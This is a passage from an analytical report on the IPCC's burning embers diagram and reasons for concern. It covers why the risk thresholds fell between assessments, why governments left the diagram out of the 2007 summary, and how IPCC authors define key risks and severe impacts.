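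For extreme weather, the new evidence came largely from attribution studies. By 2022, the IPCC could report that some of the previous decade's heatwaves would have been extremely unlikely without human influence on the climate. It also cited Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the simultaneous heatwaves of 2018 in Europe, North America and Asia, and the Australian bushfires of 2019. One study found that 1°C of warming had already multiplied the number of people affected by six kinds of extreme event by 2.3. Yet the yellow boundary moved only from 0.6°C to 0.5°C. The research mainly raised the IPCC's confidence in the boundary, from high to very high.

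The evidence behind the aggregate column is more mixed. The 2014 boundary of 3.6°C relied on studies that found extensive damage to biodiversity at about 3.5°C. The 2018 assessment lowered it after reviewing newer work on economic losses, extinction risk and the shrinking ranges of species, especially insects, which ecosystems depend on. The economic evidence is weak. According to the 2022 chapter, estimates of global economic damage differ even for today's warming, mainly because researchers use different methods. The ecological studies therefore probably account for much of the shift.

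New research on the distribution of impacts mostly narrowed the temperature range for the transition to high risk. The start of this red transition, where risk begins to become high, moved only from 1.6°C to 1.5°C, while the end fell from 2.6°C to 2°C as studies of regional harm at 2°C accumulated. In one cited study, the risk of maize harvests failing in several major growing regions at once rises from 6% to 40% at 1.5°C. Narrowing the range from the top lowered its midpoint, even though the start barely changed.

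For large-scale singular events, Greenpeace gives new findings about the loss of ice sheets as one of the reasons for the drop.

### Temperature scale, definitions and adaptation

Revisions to the temperature record cannot explain the fall, because they work in the opposite direction. Between the 2014 and 2022 reports, IPCC scientists raised their estimate of past warming by about 0.08°C after correcting biases and handling gaps in the data better. Past impacts are therefore now matched to higher temperatures. For example, if a reef died in 1998, its death is now linked to a slightly higher level of warming. On the revised scale, the 2014 red boundary for unique systems is 1.7°C, so the like-for-like fall is 0.8°C rather than 0.7°C. The revision also partly explains why the yellow boundary for distribution went up.

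Marbaix and colleagues point out that several boundaries moved by roughly 1°C between the two reports, more than ten times the size of the revision. Two other problems with the scale are also small. The 2001 report's nineteenth-century baseline may differ from 1850–1900 by up to 0.1°C, and measuring air temperature above the sea instead of water temperature makes a difference of about the same size.

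Changes in the colour definitions are harder to rule out. All the definitions changed between 2001 and 2014, so comparing the 2001 chart with a later one mixes new evidence with new wording. The definition of purple changed again between 2014 and 2022. The 2014 version required very high risk on all the criteria for key risks, which was arguably harder to meet than the 2022 version. This may account for some of the 1.1°C fall in the purple boundary for unique systems. Red required severe and widespread impacts in both 2014 and 2022, so a change of wording can't explain why the red boundary fell between those reports.

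Earlier assessments of extreme weather looked mainly at the hazard, such as how often heatwaves occur. By 2022 there was enough research that the assessment also considered who was exposed and how vulnerable they were. The assessed temperature also depends on how much confidence is required. The 2022 assessment ended the red transition for extreme weather at 1.5°C with high confidence, but would have ended it at 1.3°C if medium confidence had been enough.

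The assumption of little or no adaptation affects only the boundaries that depend on projections. Coral that died in 2016 died despite whatever people had done to protect it, so this assumption can't have lowered the red boundary for unique systems by much. It can matter a great deal for projected harm to people. In 2018, IPCC authors assessed heat-related illness and death on the assumption that people would adapt only spontaneously, and rated the risk from 1.5–2.5°C of warming as between moderate and high. Later authors considered three levels of adaptation, and their ratings for the same range of warming ran from moderate to very high.

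### How much is a change of judgment?

The IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report printed the reasons for concern from 2014 and 2022 side by side and attributed the changes to new evidence and knowledge. But the 2022 chapter suggests that standards of severity changed too. It rated a substantial number of unique systems as already at high risk in 2000–2010, when warming reached about 0.85°C. The 2014 report came out after that decade had ended, yet it put the boundary for high risk at 1.6°C.

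Some of the research about those years did appear later. A 2020 study attributed local extinctions up to 2012 to extreme temperatures, and another from the same year linked climate change to declines of up to 35% in the number of bumblebee species found in places across Europe and North America. New evidence about past damage is a legitimate reason to move a boundary. But Arctic sea ice in September lost 55–65% of its volume between 1979 and 2010, and scientists knew well before 2014 that it was shrinking. The 2022 assessment seems to have called such losses severe more readily.

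In 2017, O'Neill and colleagues checked the 2014 judgments against newer research and confirmed most of them. The following year, the special report on 1.5°C lowered the red boundary for aggregate impacts by more than a degree. That shift may reflect a change of authors as well as the studies published in between. Five of the seven authors named on the 2014 chapter also signed the 2017 review, so they were largely checking their own work. Only one of the seven, Rachel Warren, is among the 18 authors named on the 2018 chapter.

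This turnover is typical. Three of the 2001 chapter's 14 authors co-wrote the 2009 paper, and two of the seven authors from 2014 were among the 14 lead authors in 2022. Different people may well have different ideas of "severe", but one unusually pessimistic group can't be responsible for two decades of movement in the same direction. Still, the teams were not fully independent, because each knew the previous team's numbers, and the 2022 team explained its own as revisions of the earlier ones.

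Research has also concentrated on the temperatures that governments argue about. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that the focus on 1.5°C and 2°C since the Paris Agreement of 2015 may have left fewer studies of greater warming. If most studies compare 1.5°C with 2°C, authors will find most of their evidence of worsening risk between those two temperatures and will tend to place the boundaries there. The diagram may have contributed to this focus. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (2021) argues that the diagram helped establish the idea of a temperature threshold, although the IPCC never explicitly prescribed one.

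New evidence probably explains most of the fall in the red boundary for unique systems, because experts could rely on observed damage instead of projections. It is a weaker explanation for aggregate impacts, where authors have to weigh disputed economic estimates against ecological losses, and a new team can reasonably weigh them differently. A better test of whether evidence or judgment moved the boundaries would be to ask the 2022 experts to set them using only the studies available in 2014.

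### The embers database and the Seventh Assessment

The database that Marbaix and colleagues built makes such comparisons easier. Version 1.1.0, published with their January 2025 paper, covers every ember the IPCC has drawn since 2001. But almost 90% of these come from the Sixth Assessment cycle, which ended in 2023, and the reasons for concern are the only columns that authors have reassessed over several reports, so the database allows few comparisons over time so far. Coverage is also uneven, with 54 embers mainly about ecosystems, six mainly about infrastructure and no regional set for Asia.

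Despite the revisions, average risk across the regional and system embers still rises by about one level for each extra degree of warming near 1.5–2°C. An analysis of the 2014 results had reached the same conclusion almost ten years earlier. Marbaix and colleagues want future authors to reassess the same risks using the same definitions, and to change methods only where necessary and with good documentation. They also ask for experts' reasons to be recorded during the elicitation, so that later readers can tell why a boundary moved.

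The Seventh Assessment Report could do this. Governments agreed the outline for its Working Group II volume at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. The IPCC (2025) document of 1 March lists "Reasons for Concern" among the topics of Chapter 2, on vulnerabilities, impacts and risks. The IPCC's January draft had "Reasons for Concern across scales", which pointed more clearly towards combining the global columns with regional ones. Neither document explains the change, and the shorter wording does not rule out regional columns.

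Governments also removed a separate item on "risks from responses" and the references to overshoot (warming that passes a limit and later falls back). Marbaix and colleagues had suggested that embers could cover both. Under the agreed text, the authors are still to assess key risks at different levels of warming, development and adaptation. If they apply this to the reasons for concern, they will need to keep one set of columns with little or no adaptation so that readers can compare the new boundaries with those of 2022.

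## Why was the diagram left out of the 2007 summary?

The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) is the only assessment report since 2001 without a burning embers diagram. Some of its authors drew an updated version, but in April 2007 governments decided not to print it in the Working Group II Summary for Policymakers. It appeared in a scientific journal in 2009. Four governments, usually said to have blocked the diagram, probably did influence the decision, but the evidence comes mostly from the people who drew it. They had also made it easy to block by finishing it so late.

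### A late proposal

The fullest account is a doctoral thesis in geography, *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (Mahony, 2013). Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on versions of the diagram and read governments' comments on drafts.

In 2004 the IPCC asked the authors writing Working Group II's Chapter 19 to update the reasons for concern. At first they updated only the text, and the draft they sent to governments reprinted the 2001 diagram. Australia's reviewer found the old diagram helpful and suggested pairing it with a new one. The authors replied that they could defend their written discussion, but a new diagram would have to wait for the report's overall findings.

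Later, over dinner, a few American authors who had worked on the diagram before decided to propose an update after all. It was too late to put it in the chapter, so they planned to take it straight to the Summary for Policymakers. This was a procedural problem, because the summary is supposed to be consistent with the underlying chapters, and none of them contained the figure.

### What governments had said about the chapter

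Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on Chapter 19. The United States wrote 39% of the comments and more than half of the words. One American reviewer complained that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and wanted it deleted unless it was significantly rewritten. The authors replied that they had taken care to separate scientific judgments from value judgments, and that the IPCC had told them to address Article 2.

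The draft also contained a sentence saying that ethical, moral or religious arguments may inform value judgments. The United States asked the authors to cut it, warning that they would otherwise get into "discussions of theology", and urged the IPCC to "stick to science". France also wanted the sentence removed. The US reviewer was objecting only to this sentence, though some later accounts apply the word "theological" to the whole chapter.

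Germany's reviewer wanted the chapter to say more about warming of up to 2°C, arguing that ecosystems would already suffer severely at that level and that politicians were discussing it as a limit. The European Union had adopted 2°C as a climate goal in 1996. The authors refused, saying that individual policy goals were outside the chapter's scope. But their own draft included a graph of the chance of passing a threshold labelled "DAI-EU", for the European Union's view of dangerous anthropogenic interference. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was partly political and therefore irrelevant. The authors agreed and renamed the threshold a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", which is the EU's 2°C limit measured from 1990.

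The two governments had disagreed in much the same way about the 2001 report. The United States called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and did not want the chapter to imply that this evidence was good enough to inform policy. Germany complained that the diagram made serious harm look too distant, when corals were already bleaching and glaciers retreating.

### The Brussels session

Governments met in Brussels from 2 April 2007 to approve the summary. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, had reporters there. Its *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) has one paragraph on the diagram. Germany, Austria and Spain asked for such a figure, and a side group working on tables of impacts saw it on Wednesday morning. Switzerland found it too vague. Italy supported it because policymakers knew it from the 2001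 report. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested putting it instead in the Synthesis Report, due that November. Spain replied that the two documents had different audiences. On Thursday the working group agreed to leave the diagram out.

The people involved later explained this decision in several ways.

The best-known explanation is that four governments opposed the diagram. Andrew Revkin reported this in the *New York Times* in February 2009, after interviewing lead authors. In the passage Grist quotes, Revkin cites them as saying that the main opposition came from officials representing the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, named the same four in his memoir that year. He told Revkin that they had called the diagram "too much of a judgment", which he thought illogical because the 2001 version had been a judgment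 too. The two accounts are not independent, since Schneider was one of Revkin's sources. Schneider also co-wrote the paper that eventually published the diagram.

IISD's reporters recorded a milder version of what the United States said about the diagram, and nothing that China, Russia or Saudi Arabia said about it. Those three countries did oppose putting emissions scenarios beside the table of impacts, and the scenarios were removed. The United States and Saudi Arabia also objected to a sentence that linked the report's findings to Article 2 and dangerous interference. The approved version says only that the findings may "help decision makers make appropriate responses to the risks of climate change". But Russia wanted to keep the reference to Article 2, so the four countries did not always take the same position. China's reviewer had even praised the chapter for saying that science alone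 cannot define danger.

The session record gives some support to the claim about the United States, but the claim about the other three rests on what participants said afterwards. The participants may well be right, because IISD's reporters were summarizing a week of talks, some of them informal, in a few pages and could have left things out. The IPCC (2007) also kept the draft summary behind a password for governments, which limits what outsiders can check.

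Some scientists also disliked the diagram. According to Revkin's post, *Climate 'Embers' Burning Brighter* (2009), they found the colour bars "too vague or subjective", while some governments found them "too unnerving". Schneider's memoir mentions sceptical scientists from other countries, and *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) reports objections within the Working Group II hierarchy. All of this comes from participants' accounts. The closest thing to a scientist's objection in the session record is Switzerland's remark, which came from a government delegation.

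The scientists had a point, judging by what the 2001 authors told Mahony. One economist recalled that the team made the columns "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", because everybody was tired of fighting and assumed that nobody would take the chart seriously. Another author remembered a draft with blue at the bottom of the aggregate column, to show that slight warming might bring net economic gains. The team removed the blue because the studies disagreed. These are memories of meetings held about ten years earlier, and other interviewees described the placing of the colours as very conservative. But reviewers for *Nature* and *Science*, who presumably had no oil exports to protect, also complained that the 2007 update was subjective and that they could not trace the reasons for each decision.

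Mahony and Hulme think several causes combined, including tight deadlines and the diagram's absence from the chapter, which gave delegations a procedural reason to reject it. The shortage of time is well documented. Delegates did not reach the last two of the summary's five sections until after ten o'clock on the final scheduled evening, and the meeting closed 19 hours late. They dropped a table of regional impacts after several countries said there was no time to finish it. IISD's reporters did not record anyone making the procedural objection to the diagram, so the evidence for it again comes from participants' accounts.

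The procedural problem was probably enough to keep the diagram out. Governments approve these summaries by consensus, so a delegation that disliked the diagram for any reason could point out that it was not in the chapter, and its supporters would have had no good answer. Procedure may not have been the real motive, though. The Synthesis Report gave governments a second chance to print the diagram, in the place the United States had suggested.

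### What the Valencia session approved instead

When governments met in Valencia from 12 to 17 November 2007, Belgium began by asking for new figures on the reasons for concern, while the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted the report kept as short as possible, according to IISD's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007). The agreed length for the summary was five pages, but the final version had 23, so lack of space can't have been much of a reason to leave the diagram out.

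A side group met seven times to discuss the reasons for concern. The United States argued that the section did not fit the outline agreed in 2004 and questioned the group's mandate. *The IPCC Synthesis Report and the Valencia Meeting* (2007), by the Malaysia-based advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the United States proposed deleting the section. If so, the American suggestion in April was probably about more than finding a better place for the diagram.

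Belgium then asked for a figure showing past and future reasons for concern. This time, according to the record, the authors raised the obstacle, saying the figure would be difficult to produce. That is puzzling, because a version already existed in April. Delegates agreed to use an existing figure on risks to ecosystems instead.

The section survived as text. The approved summary says that the five reasons for concern are "stronger" than in 2001, because authors were more confident about many of the risks, and expected some to be larger or to occur with less warming. A short passage on each one follows. Third World Network sets out the wording, which runs roughly as follows:

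- Unique and threatened systems face significant risks from global warming of 1–2°C above 1990 levels.
- Droughts, heatwaves and floods will increase, with higher confidence than before.
- The people in the weakest economic position are often the most vulnerable.
- Any early economic benefits will peak at a lower level of warming than the previous report had estimated.
- The sea will keep rising for centuries, by much more than it did in the twentieth century.

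Only the first of these gives a level of global warming. With the diagram, a reader could have looked across at 2°C and seen a judgment for all five categories. With the text, the reader learned that all five concerns had grown, but could not tell by how much or compare one with another. Losing this information seems at least as important as losing the impact of a colourful chart, which Schneider complained was more powerful than words.

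The Brussels summary still included a table of impacts on water, ecosystems, food, coasts and health, arranged by degrees of warming. One of the impacts listed is water stress for hundreds of millions of people. But readers of the table have to decide for themselves how severe each impact is, whereas the diagram would have shown them the authors' view. The United States and others who wanted the IPCC to avoid judgments of danger could reasonably have seen that as an improvement.

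A group made up largely of chapter authors published the updated diagram in 2009 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They no longer needed any government's agreement, but the figure lacked the endorsement that governments give to an approved summary.

### Mahony's explanation

Schneider attributed the opposition to national interest, noting that all four governments depended on fossil fuels. Mahony thinks this is too simple, because countries also differ in where they draw the line between science and politics. He borrows the idea of "civic epistemology" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government. The term refers to the habits by which people in a political culture decide which knowledge to trust in public life.

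In Jasanoff's account, American officials work in a suspicious, adversarial system and defend their decisions with numbers. They try to finish measuring a risk before anyone asks whether it is acceptable, and people who want regulation usually have to prove harm first. To these officials, a chart whose colours depend on expert judgment seems to bring politics into the measurement of risk. German officials are more likely to seek objectivity by bringing all the relevant viewpoints into the discussion. The precautionary principle, which allows a government to act on early signs of harm before it has proof, also comes from German environmental law. So the German reviewers worried less about the judgments in the diagram than about whether it made the danger look too remote. Mahony developed the argument further in a journal article, *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (2015).

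This fits the review comments well, but it is hard to test with them. The comments are anonymous, and Mahony acknowledges that he cannot tell which came from officials and which from outside experts a government had consulted. Some may reflect one person's views. Indur Goklany, an analyst at the US Department of the Interior who often represented his government at the IPCC, was a prominent reviewer of the 2007 report and had written a book criticizing the precautionary principle. Other countries fit the pattern less well. France, like the United States, objected to the sentence on ethics. For both main examples, culture and interest predict the same behaviour. Germany had helped to establish the 2°C target and wanted the chapter to discuss it, while the United States was resisting emission limits and wanted less said about danger.

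The American worry that people would read the diagram as a definition of danger also had some basis. In 2004, Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea had treated the temperature at which each column turned red as a data point. They called the result a "consensus estimate" of dangerous interference, and calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of reaching it from about 45% to nearly zero. The 2001 authors, however, had said that the diagram was meant to help readers decide for themselves what was dangerous. Schneider and Mastrandrea's threshold was about 1.5°C higher than the European Union's limit, so the diagram did not necessarily favour governments that wanted a strict target.

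### The return in 2014

The diagram returned in the 2014 Working Group II summary. This time the chapter itself contained it, along with about ten pages explaining where the colours changed, so nobody could repeat the procedural objection of 2007. American politics had changed too. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe, one of the diagram's original authors, had published a version for the United States with an extra column for national security. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, showed him the paper. It is therefore hard to say whether the diagram returned because of better preparation or a friendlier government.

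Governments argued about dotted lines across the diagram at particular temperatures, including 1.5°C and 2°C, the limits then under discussion in climate negotiations. Martin Mahony writes on his blog that the figure became cluttered with competing policy preferences. The United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, eventually proposed removing all the dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

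Removing the lines was a sensible way to avoid favouring one side. They contained no evidence about climate impacts, and readers could still find 2°C on the axis, but the lines would have encouraged them to compare the limits that governments had proposed and ignore the temperatures in between. The British proposal is also hard to explain by national interest, because the United Kingdom was then in the European Union, whose target was 2°C. This change made the diagram neutral only between policy targets, because the colours still showed the authors' judgments about which harms were severe. People outside the IPCC could still add lines, and the diagram had already appeared with a 2°C "guardrail" across it in the report of a 2009 scientific congress in Copenhagen.

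## What makes a risk "key" or an impact "severe"?

Since 2007, Working Group II authors have also identified the risks that matter most for Article 2. They call a risk "key" if it could become severe and might therefore count as dangerous interference. Key risks are more specific than the five reasons for concern, and the criteria for choosing them also help authors decide where a burning embers column changes colour. Each of the last three assessments has included the authors' criteria for telling severe impacts from lesser ones.

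### The criteria in 2007, 2014 and 2022

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) used seven criteria to identify what were then called key vulnerabilities. The IPCC explained that a "vulnerability" could be a system such as a low-lying island, an impact such as the flooding of a coastal city, or the mechanism behind the impact, such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

In *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*, Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues (2014) separated these meanings. Risk comes from the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the physical event or trend, such as a heatwave. Exposure means that people, or things they value, are in its path. Vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm, perhaps because they are old or poor. A risk is key when the hazard, the vulnerability or both are high. A melting glacier is therefore not a key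 risk by itself, and rising seas do not put a town without flood defences at risk if it is 300 metres above sea level.

This complicates Article 2, which sets a goal only for greenhouse gases. The same warming could create a key risk in a poor and unequal future but not in a richer one, so whether a given concentration of gases is dangerous depends partly on how people live.

The IPCC's 2014 report listed five criteria for key vulnerabilities and four more for key risks, and a risk did not have to meet all of them to count as key. The 2022 report cut the list to four, partly by merging older criteria.

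| Criterion | 2007 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | Yes | Combined with probability | Yes |
| Persistence and reversibility | Yes | Yes | Split between magnitude and timing |
| Likelihood | Yes, with confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to adapt or respond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Part of magnitude | Not listed |
| Importance of the system | Yes | Yes | Named, but authors decline to judge it |
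| Exposure | No | Yes | Assessed as a condition for severity |
| Susceptibility to several stresses at once | No | Yes | Partly covered by knock-on effects, under magnitude |

### What evidence can and cannot settle

In 2007 the IPCC called scale, magnitude, timing and persistence "largely factual". It found subjective elements in importance, distribution, people's aversion to risk and assumptions about adaptation. It also acknowledged that choosing which factual criteria to use is partly a value judgment. This division is broadly right, but evidence cannot fully settle any of the criteria.

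Magnitude combines the scale of an impact, such as the number of people affected, with its intensity. Researchers can estimate both. According to the IPCC's 2022 chapter, about 250 million people are exposed to annual coastal floods today, and high warming would add 90 million by mid-century and 380 million by the end of the century. Choosing the unit is harder, as it was with the 2001 formula for risk. In 2007, the IPCC listed money, people affected, crop yields and extinctions among the candidates. For losses such as national identity, it considered a qualitative ranking more suitable than any number.

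The 2007 report says that people are more likely to consider a harm key if it will happen soon. Whether an impact arrives by 2050 is a factual question, but how much less a later harm should count depends on discounting, the practice of giving future losses less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of damage 200 years from now counts as about $2.7 million today. At 1%, it counts as about $137 million. This matters for the West Antarctic ice sheet, the report's own example, because most of the sea-level rise would come long after the melting became irreversible. The 2022 report treats time more strictly, considering dangerous interference only up to 2100. There may have been practical reasons for this limit, but it leaves most of that sea-level rise out of the assessment of key risks.

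The IPCC's 2007 assessment counted the loss of unique cultures, such as those of small island nations, as well as extinctions, under persistence and reversibility. The 2014 assessment added a test of whether people can replace what they lose or be compensated for it. An engineer can judge whether a flooded road is replaceable, but whether a new house in another country compensates someone for losing a homeland is partly for that person to decide.

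Evidence can do more to settle likelihood than any other criterion. The 2007 authors distinguished likelihood from confidence using surveys of experts, in which the central estimate shows how likely an outcome is and the spread of answers shows how sure the experts are. But some of the probabilities concern human choices. *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change* (Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2014 authors had to use their own judgment about how probable different social and economic futures were. People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Some would rather lose $10 for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, and others would prefer to gamble.

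The 2007 report judged the ability to respond by whether an adaptation was technically possible, whether people could afford it, whether they had reasons to carry it out, and whether it suited their culture. Researchers disagreed so much that the report described two camps, one optimistic about how well societies would adapt and the other stressing the obstacles. The 2014 report added the ability to reduce the hazard itself. On this view, a risk that will be large in the next few decades whatever happens to emissions is worse than an equal risk later in the century, which emission cuts could still prevent.

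Evidence can also show how harm is distributed, though whether a loss is worse because poor people bear it is a moral question.

The importance of the system at risk is the clearest value judgment on the list. In 2007 the IPCC called it "salient, though subjective" and gave the example of two mountain snowpacks of the same size, one of which supplies meltwater to many more people downstream. Hydrologists can measure the snow and count the users, and most people would then say the first snowpack matters more. But if the second feeds a lake with a fish found nowhere else, someone who cares more about preventing extinction than about human livelihoods may decide that the second matters more.

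Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the criterion becomes less subjective when the survival of a society or an ecosystem is at stake. This helps with extreme cases, because almost everyone thinks a society's survival is important. It helps less in deciding how important an ecosystem's survival is compared with other things.

The 2022 assessment tried to leave importance out. It did not judge the importance of particular risks, because some people care a great deal about preserving historic buildings and others do not, and a commuter railway matters more to some households than to others. In the working table for the assessment teams, which O'Neill and colleagues reproduce, the row for importance contains the instruction "No need to mark this one".

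But the teams could not really avoid making value judgments. The ecosystems team, for example, counted an impact as severe if a tenth or more of species were lost, or if an event killed more than half of a population. Choosing those figures requires some view of how much species and populations matter. A person who valued nature only for its usefulness might require a much larger loss of beetles than of food fish before calling it severe.

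### From 122 key risks to eight

In 2022, the authors of the regional and sectoral chapters identified 122 key risks. These range from the loss of coral reefs to wildfire in Australia and the spread of disease in Africa. To make the list manageable, the authors of the final chapter grouped them into eight "representative key risks":

- low-lying coasts, including their ecosystems and communities
- ecosystems on land and in the ocean
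- critical infrastructure, such as power and transport networks
- living standards
- human health
- food security
- water security
- peace and human mobility

Eight authors first scored how well each of the 122 risks fitted a set of possible categories, from 1 for "some fit" to 3 for "very good fit". These categories were the eight groups from 2014 and ten from an earlier draft, and the eight authors could propose others. Two of the chapter's lead authors turned the scores into a proposal, which the chapter team revised and then discussed with authors from other chapters. The exercise ran from late February to mid-March 2020.

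The scores measured how well the risks fitted the categories, not how much anyone should worry about them. Strength of evidence did not decide the list either. Peace and human mobility was a new category in 2022, although the same chapter reported too little evidence to attribute armed conflict to climate change so far, and only low confidence in severe future risks of conflict. Including the category was reasonable, because a key risk only has to be potentially severe and a war is a very large harm. But its inclusion suggests that the authors' sense of what matters affected the list.

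### A severe loss of living standards

A separate team of four to nine people assessed each representative key risk. The team had to define "severe" and then state the conditions under which the risk would become severe. It rated warming and exposure or vulnerability as low, medium or high, and adaptation as low or high. High warming means 3.0–6.2°C late this century, medium means 1.8–3.6°C and low means 0.9–2.3°C. Low adaptation means that today's trends continue, and high adaptation means that people do nearly everything they can. Each team set its own levels of exposure and vulnerability relative to the futures researchers had studied, so "high" for one risk may not match "high" for another.

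The team on living standards divided its subject into economic output, poverty and livelihoods, and reached these results:

| What is at risk | What counts as severe | Warming | Exposure and vulnerability | Adaptation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economic output | Annual losses that match or exceed those in the worst past recessions | High | Not fully assessed | Low | Medium |
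| Output in developing countries | Annual losses above the worst for any country in past recessions | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Poverty | Tens to hundreds of millions more poor people than without climate change | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Livelihoods in the places and industries most sensitive to climate | Disruption for tens to hundreds of millions more people | Low | High | Low | High |
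| Livelihoods more widely | More widespread disruption, spreading to less sensitive places and industries | High | High | Low | Medium |

In the table, the level of warming at which the risk to living standards becomes severe depends largely on what the team chose to measure. The risk is severe at low warming for fishing and farming communities in the tropics, but only at high warming when measured by world output, and both answers are defensible.

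The standard for world output is the easiest to check. If people adapt only as much as they have in the past, some studies find that warming of about 4°C would reduce world output in 2100 by 10–23%, compared with a world without warming. The IPCC puts the losses at about 5% in the 2008–2009 recession and about 3% in the 2020 pandemic, so these projected losses easily meet the standard. Other studies find losses of 1–8%, because they use different methods or assume less warming or better adaptation. A loss of 8% would be severe by this standard, but a loss of 1% would not. This part of the disagreement is empirical, and better research could narrow it.

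Research can't show that a recession is the right comparison. The team used the two most recent global slumps and not the Great Depression, which was deeper and would have set a higher threshold. In a recession, people also become poorer than they were the year before, whereas the projected loss is relative to a future that may be much richer than the present. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 80 years, it would be almost five times as large as today, and a loss of 10–23% would leave it about four times as large. Someone could reasonably say that this is not severe. Someone else could reply, as the IPCC does, that these losses would recur every year instead of ending in a recovery, and would be worse in poor countries. One estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is 12% of output by 2050.

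The team used two poverty standards, one global and one national. For the global standard, it compared the number of poor people with the number there would have been without climate change. For the national standard, it asked whether the number in a country would rise above today's. Suppose a country has 40 million poor people and would have cut that to 20 million without climate change, but only cuts it to 30 million with climate change. The extra 10 million count towards the global total, but the risk is not severe by the national standard because poverty still fell.

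The global standard is also very wide. Assuming high vulnerability, one set of estimates for 2030 is that climate change would push 35–132 million people into extreme poverty, and that whole range falls within the standard of "tens to hundreds of millions". The team justified the scale by comparing it with the effects of the 2007 rise in food prices and the pandemic, which governments treated as emergencies.

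Other teams set their standards differently. The health team's threshold was a lasting increase of about 2–4 deaths a year per 10,000 people, which is comparable to deaths from traffic accidents and from COVID-19. That is 1.6–3.2 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. The team also applied this rate to smaller groups. Diarrhoea already kills so many babies in Africa that a 5% increase would count as a severe risk for them. Whether a risk counts as severe therefore depends partly on which group the team applies the rate to. The coastal team set no global number because people differ in what losses they will tolerate.

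### Publishing the criteria

The 2022 chapter describes the IPCC's definitions of severity as transparent and based on common criteria, but still dependent on each team's judgment, and says that the conclusions and confidence ratings are "conditional on those definitions". Stating the definitions is better than just calling a risk severe, because readers can see the standard and replace it with their own. Someone who counts only losses of at least 10% of world output as severe can go back to the studies and find that the higher estimates still qualify and the lower ones do not.

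It works best where a team gave a numerical threshold. For coasts, the description of severe harm includes the irreversible loss of land and culture but gives readers no threshold to adjust.

The record behind the ratings also has gaps. O'Neill and colleagues published a table that quotes the sentences supporting each team's ratings. The entry for one of the ecosystem ratings, high exposure and vulnerability, is a question mark. The same row quotes a finding that a tenth of the world's species would be at risk of extinction, along with other ecological damage, at warming below 4°C. The corresponding sentence in the published chapter gives the warming as below 2°C. For deaths from heat, the table gives high confidence and the chapter gives medium. The table probably quotes an earlier draft. Readers can find these mismatches only because the IPCC published the table, which supports its case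 for openness, but the table doesn't explain why the ratings changed.

### Weights, experts and the people affected

None of the three reports specifies how much each criterion should count. In 2022 the IPCC left this to "author judgement", with the general rule that a risk is higher when it meets more criteria. Suppose one risk is enormous but unlikely, distant and fairly easy to manage, while another is moderate but likely, imminent and hard to manage. Counting criteria would rank the second risk higher, even though someone mainly worried about catastrophe would disagree.

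Mach and colleagues, who include the former Working Group II co-chair Christopher Field, report that in 2014 each team made its own trade-offs between probability, scale and severity. A team might have to compare the likely destruction of coral reefs in a few places with a likely but slight fall in crop yields over a wide area. They warn that a "high" risk in one region or sector is therefore not necessarily comparable with a "high" risk in another. The five-level scale may also have been too short, since the pattern of ratings suggests that some authors ran out of levels at high temperatures.

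Fixed weights would raise the same problem as adding up the five reasons for concern, and the IPCC said in 2007 that no single metric could rank the key vulnerabilities. Mach and colleagues make a better suggestion, which is that authors draw separate conclusions from different stated values. One set of conclusions might give priority to total harm and another to its distribution. Readers could then see which risks are key under both and which are key under only one.

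Experts also chose the criteria, and their choices have changed. The first draft of the IPCC's 2007 chapter had six criteria, none of them distribution. The second draft added distribution and put "importance" in quotation marks. By 2022 distribution was no longer a separate criterion, although teams were instructed to specify "severe risks to whom". The experts had some authority to choose. In the 2007 Synthesis Report, as a later IPCC paper notes, governments approved a statement that science can help by providing criteria for judging which vulnerabilities are key.

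The people most at risk had much less of a say. In 2022, IPCC authors consulted only other IPCC authors about the eight categories. The lists of team members name about 45 people, 13 of them listed under countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or Asia outside Japan. Only one is listed under a small island state, though small islands face several of the eight risks. A more even spread of nationalities would only partly fix this, since a professor from India may not share the priorities of an Indian farmer.

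The evidence is uneven too. Mach and colleagues report that in 2014, authors could not confidently list some highly relevant impacts as key risks because too few people had studied the regions concerned. The 2022 chapter's account of how people are adapting relied on a review that screened 48,816 documents and kept 1,682. The reviewers considered Indigenous and local knowledge and reports published outside scientific journals important, but left them out because they had neither the time nor an established method to search them. This matters for judgments about people's ability to respond, because some of what communities do to cope is never published in a journal.

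The 2022 instructions tried to compensate by telling teams to avoid "westernised value judgements" and not to dismiss a risk because it was local or affected few people. This probably explains why the table on living standards has separate rows for developing countries and climate-sensitive livelihoods. But the instructions still left experts to imagine what other people would find severe, when they could have asked some of them. Mach and colleagues recommended surveys and working sessions throughout an assessment, though mainly with decision-makers.

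The next assessment may involve more people, at least in planning adaptation. The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group II Contribution* (2025) includes a plan for new technical guidelines, which are to cover differences in risk tolerance between communities and ways of learning from marginalized groups. Regional and thematic chapters are also supposed to discuss people's values and beliefs. The outline for Chapter 2, where authors will assess key risks for the world as a whole, mentions none of this.

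## Does danger depend on total harm or on who is harmed?

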